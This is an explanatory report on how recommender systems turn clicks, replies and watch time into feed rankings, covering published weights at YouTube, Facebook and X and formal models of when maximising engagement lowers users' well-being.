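# Recommender objectives and user well-being: what happens when people are part of the optimisation loop

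## The argument and the terms it uses

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a person out of a set too large to look through. Social media feeds, news aggregators, music and video services, online shops and advertising networks all use one. Most recommenders need no request, so a person who opens a video app sees suggestions before typing anything. A search engine needs a query, and it tailors its results to the individual far less. Much of a recommender's usefulness comes from working without a query. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey by researchers from universities, companies and civil society, that queries alone cannot bring people the news, because nobody searches for an event they have not heard of.

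Modern recommenders grew out of collaborative filtering, a method from the 1990s. The software finds people whose past choices resemble a given user's and offers that user what those people chose. It needs no information about what a song or an article contains, only a record of which items people preferred. Content-based filtering, the main alternative, offers items similar to those the user chose before. Both methods rely on recorded choices, so everyone who uses a recommender also supplies it with data.

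A recommender is only one part of a social network, which also includes comment threads, private messages, follower counts and other people. A classmate's cruel comment is harm on social media, but it is harm by the recommender only if the ranking helped put it in front of the victim. Much of the evidence about social media and well-being doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of harm.

A recommender's objective is the quantity its builders have set it to maximise. Usually this is some form of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement added up over all users is traffic, which a company can sell to advertisers. Clicks also serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an item was worth the user's time.

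Engineers easily lose sight of the substitution. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, point out that the same system can be described as maximising relevance for the user or its click-through rate, the share of displayed links that people click. The two descriptions are not equivalent, although technical writing often treats them as if they were. For example, a search engine succeeds when a person finds the right link and leaves at once. A long stay suggests that the search results were poor, whereas on a social feed it counts as a good result.

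### Three accounts of well-being

Judging whether a feed harms someone requires a view of what it is for a life to go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines the term as what is non-instrumentally, or ultimately, good for a person. Money does not qualify because it is good only for what it brings. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) still uses this division. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in how a person's life feels. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them.

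The same feed can be harmful on one of these accounts and harmless on another. For example, a man might spend his evenings watching videos about a miracle diet. The claims are false, but he enjoys the videos and does not want to stop. A hedonist would see no harm if the evenings are at least as pleasant as whatever the man would have done instead and the diet does not make him ill. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what else he wants. If he wants to lose weight, or to believe what is true, the feed frustrates that desire even if he never finds out. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good can call him worse off regardless of what he wants or enjoys.

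A woman might follow a distant war for hours because she thinks a citizen ought to, and go to bed distressed. A hedonist sees this as harm. A desire theorist may think the service gave her what she wanted, and an objective list theorist has to weigh her knowledge against her lost sleep.

Engagement looks best as a proxy for well-being under the simplest desire theory, on which every click satisfies a desire. Few desire theorists would accept a theory that simple. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces Parfit's wording, in which what matters is what would best fulfil a person's desires throughout his life. On that view, thirty clicks after midnight can matter less than a standing wish to be rested in the morning.

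*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* goes on to dispute Parfit's three-way division, and G. E. Moore and T. M. Scanlon challenged the notion of well-being itself. The argument about feeds can still hold despite most of these objections, because it assumes only that clicking on something and being better off for it are different things, which is true on all three accounts.

The disagreement matters more when someone tries to measure the harm. Stray and colleagues find little consensus on how to define well-being. Older work used employment, low crime and prosperity as stand-ins for it, while newer surveys ask people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent." The man with the diet videos might strongly agree, and a study relying on his answer would then miss his case, however large its sample.

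### The loop as a decision problem

Burr et al. model the recommender as an agent only in the sense that it chooses actions according to preferences and a representation of its surroundings. This does not imply that it has a mind. It differs from a thermostat, for example, because its surroundings include a person with goals of her own.

In each turn of the loop, the system shows the user some items. The user clicks or shares one, ignores them all, or leaves. The system records this response, which serves both as its reward, because the objective counts clicks, and as information about what this user and similar users will click next time. It then updates its estimates and chooses again. Companies sometimes ask people what they thought of an item, but observing their behaviour is often cheaper and does not interrupt them.

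The choice at each turn has a standard mathematical form. Let *s*ᵢ be the present state of the surroundings, *a* an action open to the agent, and *s*ⱼ a state that might result. P(*s*ⱼ | *a*, *s*ᵢ) is the probability of that result given the action and the present state, and U(*a*, *s*ⱼ) is its utility, the number that stands for how good the outcome is for the agent. Then

EU(*a*, *s*ᵢ) = Σⱼ P(*s*ⱼ | *a*, *s*ᵢ) · U(*a*, *s*ⱼ)

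In words: to find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The agent then takes the action with the highest total:

*a*\* = argmax EU(*a*, *s*ᵢ), over all *a* in the set of available actions A

The same formula also describes the user. Her actions are clicking, sharing or leaving. Her probabilities are her beliefs about what she will find if she clicks each headline. She has her own utility function, and the formula does not require it to be related to the system's.

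Suppose that the system's utility is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and that it can show either a lurid story or a useful guide. The user clicks the story 12 times in 100 and the guide 8 times in 100, so the system's expected utilities are 0.12 and 0.08, and it shows the story. If reading the story is worth −1 to her and reading the guide is worth +5, her expected utilities are −0.12 and +0.40, and the system has picked the worse item for her. If she would have clicked the guide 15 times in 100, the system would have shown it instead, regardless of its value to her.

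More data would not have helped her in the first case. In this model, the designer chooses the utility function and keeps it fixed, while the system improves its beliefs through experiments on users or machine learning. Each further click improves the estimate of P but does not change U, so the system gets better at finding what people click.

The model makes two simplifications that matter later. First, it assumes that the system works through every outcome, which real systems seldom do. Many instead learn a direct estimate of how much reward an action brings, and Burr et al. compare such estimates to the rules of thumb that people use. The formula therefore describes what the system's behaviour tends towards, and the underlying computation may be quite different. Second, the model uses the user's utility function both to explain her choices and to measure how well she does, although her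 choices can make her worse off. Burr et al. allow that a person may act rationally on false beliefs and lower her own utility, and that people with limited time and attention fall back on shortcuts that misfire. Without that allowance, every click would count as proof of benefit. They also decline to tie utility to any ethical theory, so a reader can interpret it using any of the three accounts of well-being.

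### Four kinds of influence

When two agents with separate utility functions interact, they cooperate to the extent that the functions align and otherwise compete. Burr et al. classify the system's methods by which part of the user's decision each one affects.

Coercion restricts the set of actions available to a person. For example, someone who opens a feed to look something up may have to sit through a promotional video that she cannot skip. A service that requires personal data before it lets anyone in also restricts people's options. The boundary is not always clear. An antitrust case in Germany raised the question of whether Facebook had used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on data collection, or had merely offered terms that they were free to refuse.

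Deception distorts a user's assessment of the outcome. The standard example is clickbait, where a link's description is false. The user reasons soundly from that description and clicks, which counts towards the system's objective, but she gains nothing.

Trading leaves both the user's options and her information intact. The system works out what she values from her stated preferences or her behaviour, and offers items likely to serve both her and its objective. For example, a news site that wants traffic recommends the articles its readers will find most worth reading, because those are the ones they will click. The readers get articles they value without searching through thousands of items, even though, in the model, the site serves their interests only as a means to traffic.

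Nudging works through the mental shortcuts a user takes when making decisions. A feed might show her that several friends have shared an item, and social pressure may then lead her to share it too, even though she would not have done so on reflection. The information is accurate, and she remains free to scroll past the item. Nudges can also help her, as when a fitness device reminds her to do something she had already decided to do. No feed can avoid nudging entirely, because every list has an order, which affects what people choose.

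Engagement and well-being can diverge, but they don't have to, because a recommender can gain engagement through trade, by giving users something they value in return. Much of what recommenders do is plausibly trade. Stray and colleagues cite research in which more varied recommendations raised both engagement and user satisfaction, at least up to a point. Anyone who has found a favourite band through a streaming service has benefited from such a trade.

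The four kinds can look alike in the data. The log records a click on an article that changed someone's life in the same way as a click on a misleading headline. Burr et al. observe that the system can learn that an item was rewarding enough to click without learning why. If exploiting a weakness brings in more clicks than making an honest offer, a system that maximises clicks will move towards exploitation, even if nobody at the company intended or noticed it. Repeated exposure may also change what the user believes and wants, and so change the standard for judging the recommendations.

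### Users as parts of a social machine

*The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) treats the user as part of the system, whereas this report has so far described her as outside it, responding to it. The paper uses the term "social machine" for a machine in which human beings carry out some of the subtasks, while an infrastructure, nowadays a digital one, informs them and limits what they can do. A video recommender is an example. Its software cannot tell whether a film is funny, so it uses the judgements that millions of people make on such questions every day by watching or turning away.

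The participants need not share the machine's goal, or know that it has one. The paper's clearest example is the ESP game, an online game that pairs strangers at random and shows both the same picture. Each player scores by guessing the word the other will type, and since they cannot communicate, the best strategy is to type the most likely description. The players want to win, but their answers also produce a large collection of accurately labelled images. Cristianini and colleagues cite an estimate that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month. Similarly, each bidder in an eBay auction hopes to pay little and to hide his maximum price, while the rules identify the bidder who will pay most.

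Neither example involves obvious harm. The ESP players had fun and the researchers got their labels, so a difference in goals does not necessarily harm anyone. The paper shows that such a machine's goal does not have to match those of its participants.

Cristianini and colleagues use "goal" in two senses. Following the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who held that the purpose of a system is what it does, they define a machine's goal as the net effect of its choices. Elsewhere they write of a goal set from outside, such as traffic or advertising revenue. The two can differ. If a feed leaves its users lonelier, Beer's rule comes close to making loneliness part of its purpose, which would settle by definition a question that needs evidence. The argument about well-being is safer with the narrower sense, in which the goal is the objective the operator chose.

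Cristianini and colleagues compare the participants' control over the whole to that of cogs in a machine. This seems about right for a single user, but it understates the control users have collectively, because a feed would lose the traffic it exists to attract if enough of them abandoned it. The operator's control is also limited. Designers know how to write rules that steer self-interested participants to a chosen result in a few settings, such as auctions, but Cristianini and colleagues know of no general method. A social network's executives may sincerely want less outrage on their platform and still not know which incentives would reduce it.

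### The premises and two conclusions

The argument can now be set out in four premises.

1. The system selects whatever it predicts will raise a measure of the user's behaviour.
2. That measure is not the user's well-being.
3. The system has enough options to choose from, or enough influence over the user, for the measure and her well-being to come apart.
4. Nothing else in the loop corrects the gap.

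The premises support only the weak conclusion, that such a system can keep raising its measure while the user's life gets worse. People who find the premises persuasive often think they have shown the strong conclusion, that the systems people actually use do this and that the harm is large.

Premise 1 is an idealisation. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked on large commercial recommenders, report that most such systems are built around some form of engagement but also weigh many other signals, such as the credibility of a source. The more weight a feed gives those other signals, the less it resembles the model.

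Premise 2 is true on any account of well-being, but it doesn't by itself show that clicks are a poor measure of benefit. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is not temperature either, but people rely on it because the two move together. The argument also needs a reason to expect that clicks and benefit will not always move together. One reason is that a person clicks before reading the article, so the click reflects the appeal of the headline and picture.

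The possible gap between a recommender's objective and its users' well-being depends on the catalogue and on how easily people can be steered. A system that chose among ten good documentaries could maximise clicks for years and do little damage, whereas the largest platforms select from billions of items, many of which nobody has reviewed. Burr et al. cite experiments by Matz and colleagues (2017) with 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to a person's level of extraversion or openness drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Those are best cases, and relative gains of that size can mean few extra clicks or purchases when the starting rate is very low. The results show that tailoring can change behaviour, but not whether the buyers regretted their purchases.

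The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest premise to overstate. The loop does have one corrective, which is that users can leave. If a feed annoys a user and she closes it, engagement falls and the system adjusts. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a change triggers a response that counteracts it. But the system corrects for harm only to the extent that harm reduces engagement. The man with the diet videos sends no signal that anything is wrong. Someone who scrolls because he is lonely, and becomes lonelier as a result, may come back for more, and the system will count his return as success. This is positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself.

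The premise also covers only the loop itself. Operators can change the objective, competitors can offer something better, and legislators can intervene. Someone could accept all four premises and still believe that outside pressure keeps the damage small.

The strong conclusion therefore needs different evidence, on how often the two quantities diverge in practice, how much worse off people are as a result, and what they would have been doing otherwise. Stray and colleagues reviewed the research in 2022 and found conflicting results. Most of the studies were not designed to separate the effects of content selection from those of everything else on social media. For example, a survey showing that heavy users are unhappier than light users does not establish whether the ranking contributed.

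## How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

A large platform cannot compare every available action, as the decision model assumes it does, because it has millions of items and only a moment to fill the screen when someone opens the app. Engineers therefore split the work into stages, with fast, rough methods first and slower, more accurate ones afterwards. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes two stages at YouTube, one that generates candidates and one that ranks them. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes the same division at Pinterest.

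### From millions of posts to a few dozen

The first stage gathers candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces this step through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. When someone opens For You, X's default feed, the software collects about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and the rest come from about 35 sources that search the wider network. One method, similar to collaborative filtering, sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities and uses a person's similarity to those communities to find posts. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. Later stages score only the posts collected in the first stage, so a post missed there cannot appear in the feed.

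Next, a model predicts how the person would respond to each candidate, with a separate probability for each action, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The model in X's 2025 code made 15 such predictions for every post. The version X published in August 2026 makes about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. The predictions depend heavily on the person's past behaviour. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reported in January 2026 that X's model used the last 128 posts a user had engaged with.

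The software then combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Next, it adjusts some scores. In the August 2026 code, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score, so that one busy account doesn't fill the screen. A post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75 per cent. About 50 posts remain, and about 35 reach the user, with advertisements between them.

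In the last stage, the system logs what the user does. Each post it showed becomes a training example that pairs the information available beforehand with the user's response. Engineers retrain the model on these examples so that its predictions fit the latest behaviour. A user's actions can also affect her feed before any retraining, because the model uses this morning's likes to predict this afternoon's.

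The log doesn't show how people would have responded to posts they never saw, so a system that trained only on its own recommendations would keep offering what had already done well. YouTube's engineers reduced this problem by training on all viewing, including videos that people watched on other websites. X can lift a little-seen post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed, where it has a chance to collect responses.

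### Why clicks replaced ratings

Early recommenders often asked for ratings, such as one to five stars for a film. Engineers call these ratings explicit feedback, and clicks, purchases and viewing time implicit feedback, because users produce the latter without intending them as feedback.

Recommenders came to rely on implicit feedback mainly because there is so much more of it than explicit feedback. Few people stop to rate a video, but everyone who watches one leaves a record. This is why Covington and Adams trained YouTube's model on viewing rather than on thumbs-up ratings and surveys. Obscure videos may have almost no ratings, and a recommender needs some evidence about them to suggest anything beyond the most popular items.

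Ratings were also less informative than their designers had hoped, because people mostly rated videos they loved. YouTube reported in 2009 that the great majority of its star ratings were five stars, and in 2010 it replaced the stars with a thumb up or down.

Replacing ratings with clicks lost information about what people thought of what they watched. A person who gives a film two stars has watched at least some of it and judged it, whereas a click records only that the person expected the video to be worth watching. A missing click is even harder to interpret, because the person may have disliked the look of the video, been in a hurry, or never scrolled down that far.

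### Clickbait and the move to watch time

Publishers and video makers soon learned that clickbait does well when a system ranks by clicks. Covington and Adams wrote that YouTube did not rank videos by click-through rate partly because doing so often promoted deceptive videos that viewers abandoned. Clickbait was the first failure of a click objective that the industry widely recognised. Companies did not need outside critics to notice it, because disappointed users were also bad for business.

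YouTube moved from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by watch time in 2012. Its 2016 model estimated a video's expected watch time, which is the average number of minutes people watch after being shown the video, counting zero for those who ignore it.

YouTube estimates watch time by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, 20 people click, and they watch for 100 minutes in total. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click as 20 to 980. YouTube's version weights each click by the minutes watched, so the odds become 100 to 980, or about 0.102. The actual average watch time is 100 minutes divided by 1,000 showings, or 0.1 minutes per showing. The two figures are close because clicks are rare, so the model can use the odds as its estimate of watch time.

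Switching from clicks to expected watch time can reverse the order of two videos. If 10 in 100 people click a video with a faked thumbnail and give up after half a minute, while 4 in 100 click a guide to fixing a tap and watch for five minutes, the first video ranks higher by click rate (0.10 to 0.04), but the guide ranks higher by expected watch time (0.20 minutes to 0.05).

Facebook tried a similar fix in August 2014, when it announced that it would consider how long people stayed away after following a link, and how many of those who clicked went on to discuss or share the article. Someone who came straight back had probably not found what the headline promised. Two years later, Facebook also began to demote headlines worded like known clickbait.

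These repairs were improvements, but they caught only the deceptions that users noticed and reacted to. Watch time was a better behavioural proxy than the one YouTube had replaced, but it could still rank a fabrication first. Suppose a long documentary full of invented history draws 2 clicks in 100 and holds each viewer for 40 minutes. Its expected watch time is 0.80 minutes, four times that of the guide to fixing a tap. Watch time also favours long videos over short ones that answer the question just as well.

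### One score from many predictions

A social feed has more than viewing time to go on, because people also like, reply, share, follow and complain. The usual way to combine all this is a weighted sum:

score(*u*, *i*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *p*ₖ(*u*, *i*)

Here *p*ₖ(*u*, *i*) is the predicted probability that user *u* will take action *k* on item *i*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that action. This is the expected-utility formula again, with the user's possible actions as the outcomes and the weights as their utilities. (Engineers also use "weights" for the internal parameters of a neural network, but here the word means only the multipliers in this sum.)

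In a simple example, a feed ranks posts using two actions, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. It has three posts to order for one reader: a quarrel between two strangers, a friend's news about a new job, and a careful explanation of a change in the tax rules.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
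| Quarrel | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Friend's news | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Careful explanation | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The quarrel ranks first, although it is the post she is least likely to like, because replies add 0.60 to its score and likes add only 0.05.

The sum doesn't include whether a post is true or benefits the reader, so these can affect the ranking only through the responses they produce. If one of the strangers is lying, an honest post that drew the same likes and replies would still have scored 0.65. If the explanation would save the reader a large tax bill, it still scores 0.20 unless the saving makes people more likely to like it or reply.

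In this example, the friend's news ranks first unless a reply counts for more than 3.75 likes, in which case the quarrel overtakes it. The explanation ranks below the friend's news under any positive weights, because the reader is less likely to like it and less likely to reply to it. To put the explanation first, the feed would need another term in the sum, such as a prediction of how the reader would answer a survey question.

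Because the terms are added, a strong prediction for one action can also make up for a weak prediction for another. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe this as a fixed exchange rate. In the example, a rise of 0.10 in the probability of a like always raises the score as much as a rise of 0.01 in the probability of a reply, whether or not a reply was already likely. They also prove that a scoring rule has fixed exchange rates only if it orders posts exactly as some weighted sum would.

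Some recommenders use other rules. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a shopping recommender that multiplies its predictions together, with default weights of 1.5 for a click and 0.75 for a purchase. A prediction close to zero lowers the whole score, so an item that people often click on but never buy ranks low. This seems a sensible choice for a shop, though it still ranks items by what customers are predicted to do.

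### Who sets the weights

People at the company choose the weights, just as the designer chooses the utilities in the decision model. Li and Gao call this choice a judgement by the platform and distinguish it from the model's forecasting.

The judgement is partly a matter of scale and need not reflect a considered view of the value of replies. Replies are much rarer than likes, so with equal weights they would hardly affect the order. In the notes published with its 2023 ranking model, Twitter said it had originally chosen weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

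Companies use A/B tests to make such adjustments. An engineer who thinks replies should count for more might raise their weight from 10 to 12 for a random one per cent of users and leave it unchanged for everyone else. After a few weeks, the team compares the two groups. Because users are assigned at random, the team can attribute a difference to the new weight if it is larger than chance would produce. If the new weight does better, the company applies it to everyone. Covington and Adams relied on such live tests for final decisions at YouTube because improvements on past data did not always carry over to real users.

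Someone also has to choose how to measure success in an A/B test. If the team judges the test by time spent, the weights will come to favour whatever keeps people in the app, even if the formula has no term for time. A team that judged the same test by how many users deleted the app within a year might pick different weights. What a feed maximises therefore depends on how the company decides which version of the formula to keep, and companies publish much less about that than about the formula.

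Bekavac and Mayer found that X sets its ranking weights while the system runs and can give different weights to different experimental groups. Two people who open the app at the same moment may therefore see feeds ranked with different weights, so there may be no single set to discover.

### The weights that became public

Facebook is the best-known older case. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021 showed how the company scored these interactions. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for five, and a substantial comment or reshare for thirty, with further adjustments for how closely the two people were connected. The points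 depended on the type of action, so a furious comment could count as much as a kind one. These figures are out of date, and Meta, Facebook's owner, does not publish the weights it uses today. Bekavac and Mayer quote Zuckerberg as saying, on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, that the company was working on merging large language models with its recommenders.

Twitter published its weights in March 2023, along with much of its code. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, so a given probability of a reply added 27 times as much to a post's score as the same probability of a like. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75. A prediction that the user would ask to see less of something carried a large negative weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed that negative weight because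 it gave users a way to improve their own feeds, but warned that platforms change their weights often. Twitter had already updated its weights file once.

The 2023 code also contained multipliers unrelated to predicted responses. Bekavac and Mayer found that it multiplied an author's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else if the author had a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy through a subscription. Those explicit boosts no longer run in the 2025 code, but the ranking model still receives the author's verification status as an input, and outsiders cannot tell how much difference it makes.

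The 2025 release revealed less about the weights than the previous one. It listed 30 weights, all with a default value of zero. The real values stayed on X's servers, so readers could see which actions the system was able to reward but couldn't tell which it actually rewarded.

X filled this gap on 13 August 2026, when it published working values. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (the title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main ones:

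| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weight on a report multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Many readers missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. According to X, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would have no effect on the score. X also counts a negative action only if the person came across the post in the home feed, which makes it harder for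 a group to bury a post by sharing the link and reporting it together.

A reply on X now counts ten times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the example above, so the three posts would keep their order, with scores of 0.325, 0.20 and 0.10. But other terms in X's scoring formula could change the result. If the model predicted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reader would report the quarrel, that post would lose 0.234 points and fall to last place, just behind the explanation. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, which is closer to what X says about how rare reports are, the post would lose only 0.023 points and stay first.

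According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. With this bonus, the friend's news would score 0.50 and come first. This is a deliberate choice about what the feed should contain, and users quite possibly like it. The bonus applies only to the reply weight, so a friend's post that nobody is likely to answer gains almost nothing.

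Changes to the published weights may affect the ranking less than the attention they receive suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt a simplified version of the 2023 ranker, trained it on tweets about the 2024 American election, and replaced the old reply and quote weights with the new ones. Although the reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5, the two orderings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 would mean the same order). Their simulation uses only four predicted actions and leaves out the negative ones, so it cannot show how the real feed changed.

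Even this release is incomplete. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, on the grounds that spammers would use the information to get around them. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code, and the figures may already be out of date, since Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports another change.

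## Why maximising engagement can lower well-being

A ranking formula with no term for users' benefit could still serve them well if the actions it counts usually go together with benefit. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out when they do. The users in these models are far simpler than real people, but each model states its assumptions, so one can drop an assumption and see whether the harm goes away.

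### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied the bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach.

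The user in their model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self thinks ahead, and the model defines what the user really wants as what this self prefers. A hedonist might disagree with that choice and also give some weight to the impulsive self's pleasure.

The user scrolls through a feed one item at a time, and three properties of the content determine how her visit goes. Its value, *v*, is what an average item is worth to her reflective self. Its span, *q*, is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. Its moreishness, *p*, is the probability that an item triggers her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. A fourth quantity, *W*, is what she could gain by spending the time one item takes on something else.

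At first she still wants content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and she gains *v* − *W* from each. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses *W* on each one. Adding the two phases gives

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

items seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

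The reflective self foresees all this. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, she doesn't open the app and sees no items.

Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9. She then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. If the operator changes only the moreishness, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness | Items seen per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
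| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The operator sees only the middle column. As moreishness rises, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility.

Engagement and utility can also rise together. Suppose the operator finds more of what the user came for, so that her interest lasts 14 items instead of 10, and none of it is moreish. Her utility is now 14 × 0.5 = 7. A moreishness of 0.8 also produced visits of 14 items, but with a utility of 1. The operator can't tell from average session length which of the two changes has happened.

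Real content probably mixes the two, because a gripping programme is often a good one. If each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + *p*, her utility climbs from 5 to about 9.7 as the session grows from 10 items to about 12. Beyond that point, session length is a bad guide to her utility, which falls as moreishness increases and reaches zero at about 24 items.

### What the result depends on

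Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best content available only if it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value.

The longer span can mislead an operator even if the user has no impulsive self. For example, a short guide to fixing a tap might be worth 3 per item and satisfy the user after two items, while a drawn-out series might be worth 1.2 per item and take ten. With *W* at 1, the guide gives her a utility of 4 and the series gives her 2, but the series gets five times the engagement. Measuring engagement by watch time can mislead the operator in the same way.

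If neither problem is present, maximising engagement works well. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound for a catalogue in which moreishness never exceeds α and every item's value lies within β of some typical value *v*₀. The user then loses at most

2β*T* + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best possible feed, where *T* is the length of a session on that best feed. If α is 0.1, β is 0.05, *v*₀ is 1.5 and *T* is ten items, she loses at most about 1.2 out of a utility of roughly 5. Whether engagement is a good proxy therefore depends on the catalogue, and an operator who has never measured value or moreishness doesn't know which kind of catalogue it has.

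In the last row of the table, the user stays away because she is assumed to foresee her own behaviour. That assumption is probably too generous. If she opened the app expecting ten items, she would see 19 and end up with a utility of −4. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a link embedded in another service can also bring her to the platform without giving her reflective self a chance to refuse.

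They extend the model to screens that offer several previews at once. More choice helps the reflective self find something good, but it also raises the chance that at least one preview hooks the impulsive self. If each preview has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, a screen of ten will hook the user 65 per cent of the time. An operator who chooses the number of previews to maximise engagement will therefore often show too many. However, a user who fears getting stuck may become pickier about staying, and in one of their examples the number of previews that is best for her is higher than the number that maximises engagement.

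### When every click is a benefit

Maximising engagement can serve users badly even when they have no impulsive self. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), users always pick the option they value most, so every click benefits the person who makes it. Maximising engagement still serves them badly because a click counts the same whether the user mildly liked the item or loved it.

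On each visit, the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Items are either popular, which everyone likes about equally, or niche, which a few users love and the rest slightly dislike. The average value of a niche item across users is zero. If one user in 100 is a fan, for instance, a niche item is worth 99 to her and −1 to everyone else. The platform doesn't know who the fans are, but it can learn from what people choose. Each item's appeal also varies somewhat at random, so nobody's choices are completely predictable.

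The obvious policy is to show everyone two popular items on every visit. If popular items have an average value of *V*, a user picks one of the two with probability 2e^*V*/(1 + 2e^*V*), which is about 84 per cent when *V* is 1. Besbes and colleagues prove that this policy maximises engagement if fans are rare enough, even though the platform never learns who the fans are.

They compare it with a policy called PEAR, short for Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations. PEAR starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. If she picks the niche item, the estimated probability that she is a fan goes up, and she continues to see both types. Once the estimate falls below its starting value, she sees only popular items. When fans are very rare, this usually happens after one visit, because someone who isn't a fan picks the niche item only about 9 per cent of the time.

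How much PEAR costs depends on how far ahead the platform looks. The discount factor expresses this: at 0 only the present visit counts, and at 0.99 each visit counts 1 per cent less than the one before. With *V* at 1 and very few fans, PEAR compares with the popular-only policy as follows:

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
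| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The loss to ordinary users is small because it falls almost entirely on their first visit. The chance that an ordinary user picks anything on that visit drops from 84 to 76 per cent, and afterwards she is shown two popular items again. The gain to fans lasts for as long as they keep coming. Engagement hardly reflects this gain, because fans were already clicking on something 84 per cent of the time, so their click rate can rise by at most 16 percentage points.

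The average utility gain of about 54 per cent goes entirely to the fans, and everyone else is very slightly worse off. The size of the gain also depends heavily on how the model defines a fan, because the rarer fans are, the more each of them values niche items. When one user in 1,000 is a fan, that value is 999. If fans merely liked niche items quite a lot, the average gain would shrink as fans became rarer. The claim that platforms forgo a great deal of utility therefore needs evidence that some people value obscure items enormously, which seems plausible for music or a rare hobby but less so for celebrity gossip.

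Exploration also loses few clicks partly because there are two slots, so the popular item stays available as a safe choice. A video app that plays one clip at a time has only one slot, and the same assumptions then imply that showing a niche item to an ordinary user lowers the chance of a click from 73 to 27 per cent.

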